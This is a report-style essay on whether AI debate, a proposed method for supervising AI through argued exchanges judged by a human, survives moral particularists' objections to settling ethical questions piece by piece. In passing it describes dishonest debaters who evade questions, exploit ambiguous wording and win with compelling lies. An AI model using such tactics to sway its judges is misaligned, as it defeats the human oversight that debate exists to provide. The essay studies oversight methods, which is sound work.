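# Whether AI debate, which follows a single line of argument, escapes the moral particularist's objection

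## How AI debate works, and what moral particularists claim

AI debate is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence systems on questions whose answers are too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI systems take turns arguing about a question, a human judge decides which of them gave the more true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI.

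Moral particularism is a family of views in ethics on which moral judgment does not depend on moral principles. Its best-known defenders hold that whether a consideration counts, and what it counts for, dep

end on the rest of the situation. This is a problem for any method that settles a moral question one piece at a time. It is unclear whether debate is such a method, because the judge follows a single line of argument and never adds up the pieces of the whole case. No published work seems to address this question in these terms. Debate researchers write about training signals, while particularists write about human moral thought, so this report infers the connection from both literatures.

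### The rules of the game

Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. There are others they cannot perform but can grade on sight, such as a robot's backflip, an example from Irving and colleagues. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the grader to notice. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but its criticisms may be just as hard to assess, and someone or something would have to point out its mistakes too. Continuing this process leads to a debate between two opponents, which goes on until the human has enough information to decide.

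In its simplest form the game runs as follows.

1. Both agents receive a question, *q*.
2. Each agent states an answer, *a*₀ and *a*₁. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

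The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, such as to choose the agent who "said the most useful true thing". The debating and judging happen only during training. Afterwards the system can simply answer, and the procedure stops after the second step. A person doesn't have to judge every training debate, because a separate model can learn to predict human verdicts and score most of them.

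Two rules of AI debate differ from those of debating contests. The agents choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater also needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, however many good points it contains, whereas a competitive debater is penalized for every argument left unanswered. The one-flaw rule keeps debates short, but it works badly for a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, which can be sound even if any one piece is wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They add that experiments would have to show whether people can judge such debates.

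The method depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, we can hope that both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can in equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. "AI Safety via Debate" uses a result from complexity theory to support this hope for an idealised judge, and treats whether it holds for human judges as an empirical question.

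### One path through the argument tree

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the choice of where to go on vacation as its running example. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped here would pick Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so Alaska now looks right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which makes Bali possible again.

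The debate ends when one agent no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It continues even if the judge feels sure before then. The judge could well have felt sure after Bob's first answer, having forgotten about the passport, and again after Alice's reply, not knowing that an expedited service exists.

The debate leaves out many relevant points, including that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. All the points and counterpoints that bear on the question, arranged by what each one answers, form an argument tree. The whole tree explains why the best answer is best, but a single debate follows only one path through it. The rules also penalize an agent for leaving its path. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii at her second turn, Bob should have won, because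 Bali had been a sufficient answer to Alaska.

A single path can give the judge evidence about the unexplored branches because of the agents' incentives. Suppose the judge can correctly compare any two destinations. If Alice opens with anything short of the best one, Bob names a better one and wins. So Alice can win only by opening with the best, and an agent trained to win has reason to learn to do so, even though nobody ever listed the destinations for the judge. Likewise, if both agents are strong, each later statement on the path is the best its speaker could find, since the speaker had every incentive to take a better branch. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. The right opening move depends on an enormous tree of continuations that no amateur could assess, but an amateur can count the score at the end of one game between two professionals and conclude that the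 winner is probably the better player.

Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, described the same idea in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. One debater has a tree of supporting claims, and the other searches it for a leaf with a flaw. If the search ends at a sound leaf, the judge has learned something about every leaf. She added that a transcript is evidence for an answer only if the losing side played well and raised the criticisms that mattered, and that nobody should expect the transcript to be convincing by itself. Reading the whole transcript is not enough for the judge to understand why the answer is right. The judge can say that it is right provided that the unchallenged claims would have stood up to a challenge, so most of what the judge ends up believing rests on claims that nobody argued about.

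### Amplification, where a human combines the answers

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification, an earlier proposal by Christiano. Amplification builds on decomposition, which means answering a question by splitting it into subquestions, answering each and combining the answers. A human does the splitting and combining, a model answers the subquestions, and the model then trains on the combined answer. As this process repeats, the model learns to imitate a larger and larger tree of people, each working on a small part of a problem. Other models can learn to split questions and combine answers by imitating people.

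In Barnes's version of the vacation example, the traveller asks which climates they like, what flights to various places cost, and whether their passport is ready and where they would need it. A separate copy of the traveller looks into each question and reports back. The traveller then has to make a single decision based on the reports.

So amplification requires the human to think of the right subquestions and to know how the answers fit together, while debate, at least on the surface, requires neither. If nobody thinks to ask about the passport, nothing in the amplification procedure brings it up, whereas in a debate Alice mentions it because it wins her the point. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage for debate when there are too many potentially relevant subquestions for a person to choose well among them. They also say that the advantage disappears if amplification trains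 its questioner as an adversary, to help the human catch inconsistencies in the answers. The two methods are related, and either can be modified to be more like the other.

The second demand, knowing how the answers fit together, is the one that matters for particularism. In amplification, somebody combines answers at every branching of the tree, but nobody seems to combine any in the vacation debate. Whether this is true of debate in general depends on the version of debate.

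### Free and recursive debate

In a free debate the judge weighs the whole transcript. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used this form in its experiment. The judge and the two debaters took turns, and the debaters could support their claims with quotations from a text, which the interface verified as exact. After any round the judge could continue the debate or end it by giving a final probability for each answer. The rules did not narrow the dispute, so if several considerations came up, the judge had to weigh them all together.

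Barnes's team at OpenAI also began with free debates and gave them up. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work from late 2019 in which human debaters argued about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably pick the right side. The dishonest debater avoided questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the conversation back to the most attractive part of a bad argument. The team observed this while trying out rules and gives no accuracy figures, so the report is better evidence of how free debate can fail than of how often it does.

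Their remedy was recursive debate, in which each round examines one disputed part of the previous round. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims and may object to the other's claims or to the overall structure of the other's argument. The debater under attack concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection then becomes the topic of the next round, and so on until the debate reaches a depth limit or nobody challenges anything further. The judge then decides who won the last round, using the earlier rounds mainly to understand what the words in it mean, and the winner of that round wins the whole debate.

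A toy example in the same document shows the mechanism. One debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. The first debater's case includes the claim that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater says there are four, and the debate moves to that claim. In the next round they disagree only about the numbers from 6 to 10, where the first debater counts two primes and the honest debater counts one. The judge now only has to check those five numbers.

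When a debate isolates a small piece of an argument from its surroundings, the piece easily becomes ambiguous, a problem Barnes and colleagues ran into at once. For example, it may be unclear whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, or whether "the iceberg" includes the air inside it. A dishonest debater can give whichever reading suits the round. The team's fix was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate. That copy answers without information about which reading will be convenient later.

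Later work keeps this shape. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a large change to a piece of software. The reviewing debater says that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coding debater traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes a single step, a call to a library, the coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. A person can check which version is running without having read the code. This last decision, which the judge makes unaided at the end of a path, is the final judgment. (The paper's main concern is arguments whose faulty step neither debater can find.)

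*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob either objects that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the sub-claims or picks one sub-claim to pursue. After a fixed number of rounds, the human judges the single claim that is left. The sub-claims bear on the original claim only through a rule for combining them, which this protocol makes more explicit than the earlier examples do. Li and colleagues assume that this rule is a simple procedure that all parties agree on at the start.

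Their example is a claim about statistical method that everyone agrees to accept if a majority of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If she is wrong about there being a majority, at most half do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6). Bob picks one of the papers she counted in her favour at random, and the chance that she misdescribed it is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or one in four. Repeating the debate raises the odds of catching a misdescribed paper. This method checks a claim with very little reading, and it works because everyone accepted in advance that the majority settles the matter. For a moral question, somebody would have to specify an equivalent rule.

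### What particularists deny

Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, grant that someone could accept it for telling a photograph of a cat from one of a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They worried that people might not let an argument move them away from mistaken moral feelings. OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), likewise lists value-laden questions for future tests because human biases play a role in them. The particularist's worry is about how moral reasons work, so it would remain even if the judge had no biases.

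Moral generalists think that morality is best understood through principles, such as "keep your promises" or the utilitarian instruction to maximise happiness. Particularists deny this in several ways, some stronger than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes the British philosopher W. D. Ross as both an inspiration and a foil for modern particularists. Ross argued in 1930 that certain kinds of conduct, such as acts of gratitude, are always in some sense obligatory, and he called these prima facie duties. When these duties conflict, one may matter more in the circumstances, but Ross did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what a person ought to do all things considered.

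Jonathan Dancy, the most influential contemporary particularist, gave up the first kind as well. His immediate opponent was R. M. Hare, who held that moral judgments must be universalisable. Dancy read both Hare and Ross as assuming that a feature that is a reason in one case is a reason in the same direction wherever it occurs, though it is disputable whether Hare assumed this. Dancy called this assumption atomism about reasons. He defended the opposite view, holism, which holds that a feature that favours an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another.

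In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason either way. Usually one can say which part of the context makes the difference, and holists have names for these parts. An audience that will appreciate the joke is an *enabler*, because without one the humour would give no reason to make the remark. If the remark would also be offensive, that fact may be a *disabler* (the encyclopedia uses the word "defeater"), which cancels the reason the humour would otherwise have given. If the mood is unduly sombre and the joke would break it, the sombreness is an *intensifier*, which makes the humour a stronger reason. An *attenuator* makes a reason weaker. All of these are modifiers, facts that change what some other fact counts for and are not, in that role, themselves reasons for or against the act.

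A disabled reason is easily confused with an outweighed one. If the remark's offensiveness merely outweighed its humour, the humour would still count in favour of making it, and might prevail if the remark were less offensive. If the offensiveness disables the humour, the humour doesn't count in favour at all. The offensiveness may also be a reason against the remark, but that is separate from its effect on the humour. Someone who counts the humour as one point in favour and the offensiveness as two points against may therefore reach the right verdict while wrongly treating the humour as a reason to make the remark.

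Holism is the claim that any feature that is a reason in one case *could* count differently in another. This is compatible with some features in fact counting the same way every time. Holism also requires that features recur. Unless the funniness of one remark is the same kind of fact as the funniness of another, nobody can say that it counted in one case and not in the other.

Atomists can answer the example by enlarging the reason. On their view, the whole reason for making the remark is that it is funny, it offends nobody, and the audience will enjoy it. That combination of facts could favour the remark wherever it occurs. Dancy rejects this answer. One worry is that such large combinations may seldom recur, and another is that it becomes hard to say people act for reasons if every reason includes so many facts. Generalists have a different reply. They accept holism but ask whether the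 way reasons and modifiers work might itself follow rules. Holism alone also leaves open whether a finitely statable rule could lead from all the reasons in a case to a verdict.

The joke shows the difficulty for a method that breaks a question into parts. A person could answer the subquestion "Is the remark funny?" without knowing anything about the audience. They would need to know about the audience to answer "Does its being funny count in favour of making it?", and the answer from the last occasion may be wrong for this one. In a debate, the judge decides at the end of one path of argument, and in a recursive debate the decision rests mostly on the last claim in that path. The facts that determine what this claim counts for may lie on branches the debate did not follow. Does the opponent's incentive to bring up whatever matters make up for what the judge does not see, or does the particularist's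 objection apply again to the final judgment?

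## The particularist objection in three versions

To judge a moral case by way of subquestions, someone has to put the facts that might matter into words, answer the subquestions, and combine the answers. Particularists have made three claims, each stronger than the last, and each would make a different step fail if true. Matching the claims to the steps is an inference from their work.

### Holism and the answer to a subquestion

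Holists say that a reason can vary with context, and Väyrynen (2006), in *Moral Generalism*, distinguishes two ways this can happen. The reason may lose its force entirely. If Ann borrowed a book from Ben, that is normally a reason for her to return it to him, but holists say it is no reason at all if Ben stole the book from a library. A reason may also switch from counting for an act to counting against it. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, gives the particularists' example of Tyler, who tortures a cat for fun. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but particularists say Tyler's pleasure counts against this one.

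As with the joke, the problem arises in subquestions about what a fact counts for. Someone asked only whether borrowing the book gives Ann a reason to return it will probably say yes, because borrowing nearly always does. Whoever combines the answers will have no way to tell that this one is wrong.

It seems we could repair this by also asking whether the book was Ben's to lend. A case Väyrynen adapts from Dancy shows what that would involve. A woman promised to do something. Nobody tricked or manipulated her into promising, she was not insane at the time, and the act is not itself immoral, so she has a reason to do it. A holist would say that the promise is her reason and that the other facts are conditions for its being a reason. Anyone who knows the conditions can turn them into subquestions, but the repair works for morality in general only if somebody could complete the list of conditions.

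Generalists say that holism gives no reason to think such a list is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises an example about Kant from the philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge. Kant arguably thought that the prospect of advancing someone's happiness favours an act if, and only if, the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with his categorical imperative. Whether happiness counts as a reason then varies with context, as holists say, but a principle determines when it counts. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents", and moral philosophers would have no good reason to look for them. Generalists answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being non-malicious pleasure, it is no accident that malicious pleasure isn't good.

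Väyrynen grants holism for the sake of argument and builds a generalist theory around it, using hedged principles. He also shows that holism, carefully stated, is fairly modest. On his definition, holists deny only that something's being a reason in one case guarantees that it is the same kind of reason in every case. Cruelty could still count against an act in every possible case because of what cruelty is. Berker rejects this sort of definition as too weak, since even a utilitarian who thought that pleasure always counts in favour and pain against could accept it. But Berker also reports Dancy's concession that a "privileged few" reasons might never vary, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain. Subquestions about those reasons would have the same answer in every case.

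The generalists seem right that reasons can vary with context and still follow rules, but this doesn't help anyone who has to write the subquestions without knowing the rules. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge (2007) worry that particularism, combined with holism, suggests that an enormous range of considerations can be reasons for action. If particularism is true anyway, this is also a problem for decomposition, because no checklist would cover all of those considerations.

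### Whole reasons

Jonathan Bennett, Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz have each proposed a version of the atomist reply, on which the whole reason includes the conditions it depends on. Cullity's paper in *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002) gives three arguments for this view.

One reply to holism is that a fact is a reason only if it is enough by itself to give someone a reason. The fact that Tyler would enjoy something isn't enough, because some enjoyment is sadistic, so the reason must specify the kind of enjoyment. Raz starts from the premise that nothing about value is arbitrary, so if enjoyment counts in favour of one act and not another, some difference between the cases must explain why. Holists leave that difference out of the reason, but Raz thinks a reason should include everything relevant to evaluating the act. Crisp points out that the names of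 virtues and vices usually supply the explanation, since doing what one enjoys is sometimes prudent and sometimes cruel. For Crisp, prudence and cruelty are the ultimate reasons, and each always counts the same way. In *Ethics without reasons?* (2007), he objects that Dancy's examples of variable reasons are all non-ultimate reasons.

Holists respond with a comparison that Väyrynen lays out. Water, light and nutrition make a plant grow. They wouldn't do so in a hard frost, but we don't say the absence of frost is part of what makes the plant grow. In the same way, the absence of fraud can be necessary for a promise to give a reason without being part of the reason. Cullity also thinks the three arguments fail, though he believes only some reasons vary.

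Whole reasons would not rescue decomposition even if Crisp and Raz were right. A subquestion about a whole reason has the same answer everywhere, but only because it includes everything that could have changed the answer. Cullity notes that a whole reason involving pleasure would have to exclude more than sadistic enjoyment. There is also malice that isn't quite sadism, enjoyment of the sight of harm without any malice, and enjoyment of destruction that hurts nobody. The only short way to cover the exceptions seems to be an evaluative word, such as "innocuous". But "Would this be an innocuous pleasure?" is itself a moral question, as is "Would this be cruel?", and a person needs to know the context to answer either.

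### No combination rule, and the recombination

Even if every subquestion is answered correctly, including how much each reason weighs in this case, someone still has to get from the reasons to a verdict.

Berker describes a three-level picture that particularists share with many of their opponents. Nonmoral facts about an act give rise to reasons, each with a direction and a weight, and the reasons together make the act right or wrong. Holism is about how the facts give rise to reasons. How the reasons determine the verdict is a separate question. Some mathematical function must take the reasons to the verdict, because any pairing of inputs with outputs is a function. Berker attributes to particularists the view that nobody could write this function down in a finite formula, which he calls *noncombinatorialism*. He quotes a weaker statement from Dancy, that the way reasons combine is "not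 necessarily determinable in any simply additive way", and infers the stronger claim from the rest of what Dancy and other particularists say.

A comparison with the philosopher G. E. Moore helps separate this claim from holism. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, contrasts two ways in which the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Moore holds that each part keeps its own value from case to case, but the value of the whole can still differ from the sum. Dancy holds that even the values of the parts change with context. Moore's view therefore allows us to value each part separately, as long as we don't just add up the results, while Dancy's implies that valuing the parts separately may go wrong too.

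Without a combination rule, the recombination step can't be automatic. Li and colleagues' debate protocol, for example, would lack the agreed procedure it depends on. Amplification is less vulnerable to the objection because a human does the combining and can use judgment. But nobody could check that judgment against a rule, and a model trained to imitate it would have only examples to learn from.

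People who aren't particularists can have this worry too. According to Väyrynen's *Reasons and Moral Principles* (2018), Ross thought that his duties combine in ways too complex and context-sensitive for general principles to capture. Berker instead reads Ross as adding up weights that no general rule can set. On either reading, someone has to exercise judgment about the case as a whole. Väyrynen adds that philosophers still don't adequately understand how reasons combine, so even someone who is sure that a combination rule exists can't yet use it.

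### Whether "counting in favour" still means anything

Berker argues that particularists can't combine holism with noncombinatorialism, because the combination makes it unclear what a reason is. He starts with an analogy from physics. In a simple Newtonian world, the gravitational force between two particles is the same whatever else is nearby, and the total force on a particle is the vector sum of the individual forces. Now suppose that each individual force depends on all the other particles present, and that no finite formula gives the total force from the individual ones. It is hard to say what an individual force would be in such a world. We couldn't use it to work out how the particle would move if no other forces acted on it, what would happen if we removed it, or what it adds to the total.

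Dancy then considers four accounts of what a reason for an act is. One is that a reason is a fact that would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant. Holists can't accept this, because such a fact would be a reason in every case. Another is that a reason is a fact whose removal would make the act less right. Holists can't accept this either, because removing one fact may change what the others count for. In Dancy's example, friendship may be a reason to do something for a friend, even though doing the same thing for someone who isn't a friend would be better still.

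The other two accounts are that a reason counts in favour of an act's being right, and that it simply counts in favour of the act. Berker thinks they face the same problem, which a little arithmetic shows. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the weights of two reasons, positive if they favour the act and negative if they oppose it. Suppose that *r*₁ = −3 and *r*₂ = 1. Here are three of the functions Berker considers, with these numbers put in:

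| How the reasons combine | Total | Effect of the reason against |
|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ + *r*₂ | −2 | lowers the total from 1 |
| *r*₁³ + *r*₂ | −26 | lowers the total from 1 |
| *r*₁² + *r*₂ | 10 | raises the total from 1 |

With the last function, a reason against the act strengthens the case for the act, so it is odd to say that the reason counts against it. Berker concludes that "counting in favour" makes sense only if reasons for an act always raise the total and reasons against it always lower it. He calls such a function *quasi-additive*. Most possible functions are not quasi-additive, and Berker doesn't see how particularists could know that the true one is quasi-additive if they also say that nobody can write it down.

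Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that a person can tell what a reason contributes in the present case without knowing how reasons combine in every other case. She imagines that we sometimes just add the weights of the reasons and sometimes double the weights of the opposing reasons first, with no finite rule for when to double. Such a function can still be quasi-additive. Berker had anticipated functions that switch rules between cases, and gives one that fails. If we add the weights but subtract 500 whenever *r*₁ is exactly 10, a favourable reason of weight 10 lowers the total by 490. Lechler rightly answers that only some of these functions have this problem, but her own example avoids it only if a new reason in favour never triggers the doubling.

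Dancy complicates the defence by saying that "reasons are like rats", because two on the same side may turn and fight each other. Lechler illustrates this with someone choosing between two bars. Bar A has live music, which is a reason to go there, but the musicians are bad, which is a reason against. The person then learns that the musicians play folk, which the person doesn't much like, but in which bad playing is less bothersome than in other music. The folk music is directly a reason against going, but its indirect effect of weakening the other reason against is larger, so the person is less reluctant to go overall. Lechler argues that we can coherently call something a reason against an act as long as its direct contribution goes against the act.

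The example also shows that Dancy and Berker think of weighing differently. Berker writes as if we first find all the reasons and their weights and then combine them. On Dancy's account, as Lechler explains it, a person takes in one consideration at a time, and each may change the weights of those already considered. This complicates decomposition, because a helper who reported how much the bad musicianship mattered before anyone mentioned folk would have given a reasonable answer that later needed changing.

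I don't think decomposition gains much even if Berker wins this argument.

Particularists could concede that there is a combination rule, but somebody would still have to find it. Even those who agreed to add up the weights would have to settle whether the right act is the one with the most reason in its favour or any act with enough. Berker suggests a more radical response: particularists could stop treating separate reasons as what makes acts right or wrong, and hold that the entire situation gives an act its moral status, with no part doing so alone. He points out that they would then lose their existing arguments, which are all about reasons. But if the view is true, there are no separate moral pieces for decomposition to work with.

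### Discernment and the stating of the case

Some particularists make a stronger claim about good moral judgment. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes a kind person as having a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and he counts what it delivers as knowledge. This person knows what to do on each occasion "not by applying universal principles, but by being a certain kind of person". Dancy similarly described a "contentless ability" to discern what matters when it matters.

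On this view a good judge may be unable to explain a verdict fully. *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a course handout on McDowell, summarises his discussion of hard cases, in which the reasons eventually run out and all one can say is "You just don't see it." McDowell takes seriously the possibility that the verdict in such a case can't be deduced from principles. If moral knowledge did consist in deducing verdicts from principles, running out of reasons would only show that somebody wasn't clever enough to finish the deduction.

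If good judges respond to things they can't put into words, the first step, stating the case, may leave out what would have decided the matter. Every later step relies on that description, so answering every subquestion correctly won't reveal the gap.

A complete description would avoid the problem in principle, because both sides generally accept that two situations can't differ morally without differing in some nonmoral way. But a complete description would be full of irrelevant facts, so somebody has to choose what to include. Particularists who draw on McDowell doubt that there is a rule for choosing. As Cullity presents their argument, no finite list of our descriptive concepts picks out exactly the cases that an evaluative concept does. A person can learn to recognise cruelty without being able to say, in other terms, what all cruel acts have in common.

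Generalists reply that morality can have rules even if people judge by perception, just as grammar has rules even though a fluent speaker can simply see that a sentence is ungrammatical. McKeever and Ridge go further and argue that reliable moral sensitivity is possible only if morality has enough of a pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the perceptual model was meant to press generalists to explain why principles should be central to moral theory if the best judges don't consciously use them. It was probably never meant to prove particularism.

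Only so much of moral judgment could be inexpressible. Both sides agree that we sometimes know what it would be right to do in a hypothetical case. We usually learn of such a case through a description, so good judges must at least sometimes be able to work from one. Both sides also accept that a wrong act must be wrong because of its other features. These points suggest that good judges can often discern what is right from a description, though its writer may have used discernment to decide what to mention.

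Other particularists compare moral knowledge to a skill, such as riding a bicycle. Acting well takes more reasoning than that, so a more promising suggestion is that the skill lies in using generalisations that have exceptions. Richard Holton takes "lying is wrong" to mean that if an act is a lie *and that's it*, then it is wrong. "That's it" means that, given the facts, no other principle overrides this one. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say that lying is wrong under normal conditions, which don't hold in a game where deception is part of the fun. To use either version of the principle, a person has to judge whether anything else in the situation matters.

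Väyrynen's later paper makes a similar point about principles in general, using an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The rule "No vehicles in the park" doesn't settle whether a Jeep that stands in the park as a war memorial is forbidden, so somebody has to decide. Generalists therefore need some discernment too, and showing that moral principles exist would not be enough to answer this version of the objection.

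*Moral reasoning without rules* agrees with particularists that usable rules can't capture our moral judgments, but argues that their reliance on discernment leaves no room for genuine reasoning or argument. If two people see a situation differently and neither can say more, they have nothing left to argue about. The paper proposes looking for the answer that fits best with our settled judgments, which would give the two people something to discuss.

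### What each version asks of debate

Suppose a debate about Ann's book narrows to whether she borrowed it from Ben, and nobody mentions the theft. The judge could be right about the borrowing and still reach the wrong verdict. Debate can answer the objection from holism if a debater can raise the theft in time and has an incentive to do so.

If there is no rule for combining moral reasons, the force of the objection depends on whether the final judgment requires weighing them. A judge who only has to check which of two descriptions of a fact is correct may not need to weigh moral reasons, but someone must already have established that this fact settles the moral question. If the judge must weigh several reasons, defenders of debate need to show that the judge can do so well after hearing only some of them.

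The test for discernment is whether the judge can learn enough from what the debaters say. Two people with equally good moral judgment might reach different verdicts because one knows the situation at first hand and the other has only read the debate. If neither debater could put into words what makes the difference, then even honest and skilful debaters would not be enough.

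## Why debate might escape the objection

In a debate about whether Ann should return the book, the side arguing that she shouldn't wins by bringing up the theft, so it has an incentive to look for such facts. The best reply to the particularist starts from this incentive and extends what debate researchers have said about holidays, images and prime numbers to moral questions.

### A promise made under threat

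In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy uses an argument about a promise to explain how reasons depend on conditions. *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance* (Vorobej 2012) sets the argument out and corrects it. In the argument, someone promised to do something, was not under duress at the time, is able to do it, and has no greater reason not to, so she ought to do it. For Dancy, only the promise favours the act. Her ability and the lack of duress are enablers, because if either were missing, the promise would give her no reason to act. The lack of a greater reason is a different sort of enabler, because the promise still gives her a reason even when a stronger one defeats it.

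In a debate about a case like this, the question might be whether Maria ought to help her brother Luis move house on Saturday. Alice says she ought to, because she promised. Bob says she need not, because Luis had threatened to send her employer some private messages unless she agreed. If that is true, the promise gives Maria no reason to go, and a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice replies that a month later, after Luis had deleted the messages and apologised, Maria told him unprompted that she would still come. The judge should now side with Alice, unless Bob knows of another relevant fact, for example that Maria has since broken her wrist.

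Each reply changes what an earlier statement counts for, which is how holists say modifiers work. The threat stops the promise from counting as a reason, and Maria's free renewal makes it count again. A seminar handout on Dancy, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), extends his vocabulary to such chains. It adds enablers of enablers, disablers of enablers, and "flippers", which turn a reason for an act into a reason against it. A philosopher might object that the first promise never counted and that Maria's later message was a second promise. The judge doesn't have to settle this, because Maria ought to help Luis on either account.

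Vorobej's correction helps the case for debate. Dancy writes that without the premise about ability, the promise would give no reason to act. Vorobej points out that this can't be literally right, because the promise still supports the conclusion if we delete the premise from the argument. The promise stops giving a reason only if the premise is *false*. So Alice can leave all the enabling conditions unsaid. Her silence does no harm if they all hold, and if one fails, Bob can win by saying so. The debaters need to notice only the conditions that fail in Maria's case, so neither needs a complete list of the conditions on promises.

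Amplification can also follow a chain like this. Irving and colleagues note that a later subquestion may depend on the answer to an earlier one, so a human who learned of the threat could then ask whether Maria had renewed the promise. But the human would have to think of both questions.

Dancy argues that if we keep adding enablers, and conditions on the enablers, we may end up listing nearly everything about the situation. He is attacking the idea of whole reasons, but the same growth would make debates unmanageable. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* doubts that the list grows this long, and says it is hard to think of more than three or four candidates for any of Dancy's cases. Even if the list of possible modifiers is endless, debate has some protection because debaters can win only with the ones that are actually present.

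If both debaters are strong, the judge might hear very little of this. When the debate proposal appeared, a reader asked Irving and colleagues why Alice would bring up the passport if she knew that Bob had a good answer. Similarly, if Bob knows that Maria renewed her promise, he gains nothing by mentioning the threat, and he may do best to agree from the start that she should go. The judge then hears only that she promised. Holists reject the inference from "she promised" to "she ought to", but the judge has a better ground for the verdict than the promise alone, because an opponent who would have won by naming a disabler didn't name one. The strength of this ground depends on how good the opponent is.

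### Revealing part of a large case

Debaters can mention the threat only if they know about it. Choosing which facts to describe may itself take moral discernment, but debate lets us put off some of that choice. Irving and colleagues allow for questions too large for a judge to take in, such as whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports the theory of cosmic inflation. The debaters have the whole picture and reveal small parts of it in their statements. Similarly, the question about Maria could come with ten years of family messages. Bob could show the judge the message with the threat, Alice could show the one in which Maria renews her offer, and the judge would read only two messages out of thousands.

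This requires that the revealed part can't be faked. As Irving and colleagues put it, there is no use in debating whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. Absences also seem to pose a difficulty, since no single message could show that Luis never threatened Maria. A game that Irving and colleagues tried informally suggests a way round this. Two players, Alice and Bob, can see a photograph and argue about whether it shows a cat or a dog. Each may reveal one pixel to a judge who can't see the photograph. Alice can state the colour of a pixel without revealing it. If Bob knows that she is lying, he can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is right. In the same way, Alice can say that nobody threatened Maria, and Bob can defeat her with one message if she is wrong.

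A second feature of debate matters more for holism. Irving and colleagues say that debate works even when it is superhumanly difficult to find subquestions that would expose an inconsistent answer. In the online discussion, they preferred debate to amplification for a related reason: an error may lie so deep in an amplification tree that training never visits it, but a debater who knows about the error can steer towards it.

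Barnes told Filan that a judge who had to choose where to look would be guessing, because the judge doesn't yet know which side has made the mistake. The debaters do know, so her team let a debater give up a small part of its score to choose the next topic. An honest debater can do this several times because it will eventually reach a real flaw and win the points back, but a dishonest one that keeps giving up points to attack a sound argument never recovers them.

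Debate doesn't require anyone to write the judge a checklist of possible reasons. The debaters don't need to know any moral principles either, as long as they can predict which fact would change the judge's mind. A debater could learn this from many past verdicts without being able to state a rule, much as particularists think people learn to see what matters. Debate still can't supply a fact missing from the record, or one that neither debater can put into words.

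### Comparing options as wholes

Particularists doubt that we can find the right act by weighing its features separately and combining the weights. In the simplest vacation debate, the judge compares Alaska with Bali and says which is better without doing this. A good judge of holidays might be unable to say how much weather matters, or whether it matters equally in both places.

The same approach might work for Maria. Suppose she has promised to help Luis move on the afternoon of her daughter's school play. Alice says Maria should keep her promise and miss the play. Bob says she should pay a removal firm to help Luis and go to the play. The judge can prefer Bob's option without deciding how many hours of lifting a promise is worth. If Alice knew of a better option than both, she should have opened with it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) includes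 a larger question of this kind, which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, among those people might ask debaters. It adds that on such questions a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer.

Comparing options this way also takes few steps. Irving and colleagues point out that two statements in a debate are enough to find the best of any number of destinations, while the depth of an amplification tree must grow with the logarithm of that number. If each person in the tree compares two options and passes on the winner, a million options need about twenty layers.

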